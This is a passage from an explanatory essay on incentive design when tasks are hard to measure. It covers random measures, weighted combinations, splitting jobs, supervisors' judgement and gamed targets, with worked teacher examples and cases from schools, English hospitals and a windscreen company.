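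Another approach is to keep people uncertain about which measure will count. Suppose the teacher with 10 hours will earn £1 for each hour she spends on one of the two tasks, and a coin toss at the end of the week decides which task counts. If she spends all 10 hours on basic skills, she earns either £10 or nothing. An even split earns £5 for certain, so a teacher who dislikes risk will choose it. If she doesn't mind risk, she has no reason to prefer an even split. The school must also be able to measure both tasks. Rotating versions of a test may do little to prevent cheating. In Chicago, cheating was not significantly more common in years when the city reused an old version, probably because the teachers whom the method caught were changing answers, which doesn't require seeing the questions in advance.

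Adding measures helps if it brings their weighted sum closer to the goal's direction. In Baker's model, suppose the goal is a₁ + a₂, one measure is a₁ and another is a₁ + 3a₂. Rewarding the first alone achieves 50% of the possible value, and rewarding the second alone achieves 80%. Two thirds of the first plus a third of the second equals a₁ + a₂, which achieves all of it. Measures can also be useful without rewards attached. Propper and colleagues used records of emergency treatment and quality to show that the waiting-time targets had not harmed other care. Hospitals had less reason to distort these records because neither area had a comparable target.

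An employer can also divide the tasks between people. If two teachers on flat wages each split their time evenly, they spend 10 hours in total on each task, for a value of √(10 × 10) = 10. If one of them teaches only basic skills, with a bonus that leads her to work 14 hours, and the other teaches only creative thinking for a flat wage, the value is √(14 × 10), or about 11.8. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend separating jobs this way, but it works only where the two tasks can be given to different people without much loss.

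A supervisor may be able to judge work that nobody can measure. Gibbons describes the manufacturer Lincoln Electric, which paid its workers by the piece but based about half of their total pay on supervisors' opinions of their cooperation, innovation and dependability. Gibbons also cites evidence that such judgements are informative. When company boards paid chief executives more or less than the usual performance measures would explain, the difference predicted how those measures would later change.

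The weakness of this method is that courts cannot enforce a promise to pay for work that a supervisor judges to be good. Employees must trust the firm to keep its promise, which it will do only if losing their trust would be expensive. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* shows that very good objective measures can make such promises impossible to sustain, because a firm that broke its promise could manage well enough with the objective measures alone. When the objective measures are less good, the two kinds of measure can sometimes strengthen each other.

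*Misaligned Agents* (2026) proposes choosing people whose own preferences offset the distortion. If pay pushes managers towards what is easy to measure, a firm can appoint managers who care more than the firm does about what is hard to measure. A school with strong test incentives might choose a head teacher devoted to music. The result is theoretical, and a firm would have to recognise such preferences in candidates who want the job.

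### When a gamed target is better than none

A target can leave people better off even when it is gamed. Suppose a teacher with a flat wage prefers creative work and spends 1 hour on basic skills and 9 on creative thinking, for a value of √(1 × 9) = 3. The school then requires 4 hours on basic skills. If she spends exactly 4, the value rises to √(4 × 6), or about 4.9. If she falsely reports one of the 4 hours and spends it on creative thinking, the value is √(3 × 7), or about 4.6, which is still higher than without the target.

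Once she has met a threshold, she has no reason to do more. This is usually a weakness, but here it protects the other task, which she would have dropped if she were paid a bonus for every hour. The school can still set the threshold too high. If she complies honestly, the best requirement is 5 hours. A requirement of 9 brings the value back to 3, the same as with no target, and anything higher leaves pupils worse off than that.

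England's hospitals seem to have been in a similar position in 2000. Waits were so long that hospitals could shorten them a lot before other care had to suffer, and the government tightened the target in steps over several years. Removing patients from the list made the results look somewhat better than they were, but patients in Scotland, where hospitals had less reason to do this, did not see the same improvement.

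Targets are also more likely to succeed when one measure covers most of the job. Gibbons cites a windscreen-replacement company that switched from salaries to paying workers for each windscreen fitted. Output rose because existing staff worked harder and the scheme attracted faster workers. Teaching is much harder to measure, and the evidence on school testing is mixed. The studies that Jacob and Levitt review found some improvement in pupils' performance, but also more teaching to the test and less attention to untested subjects.
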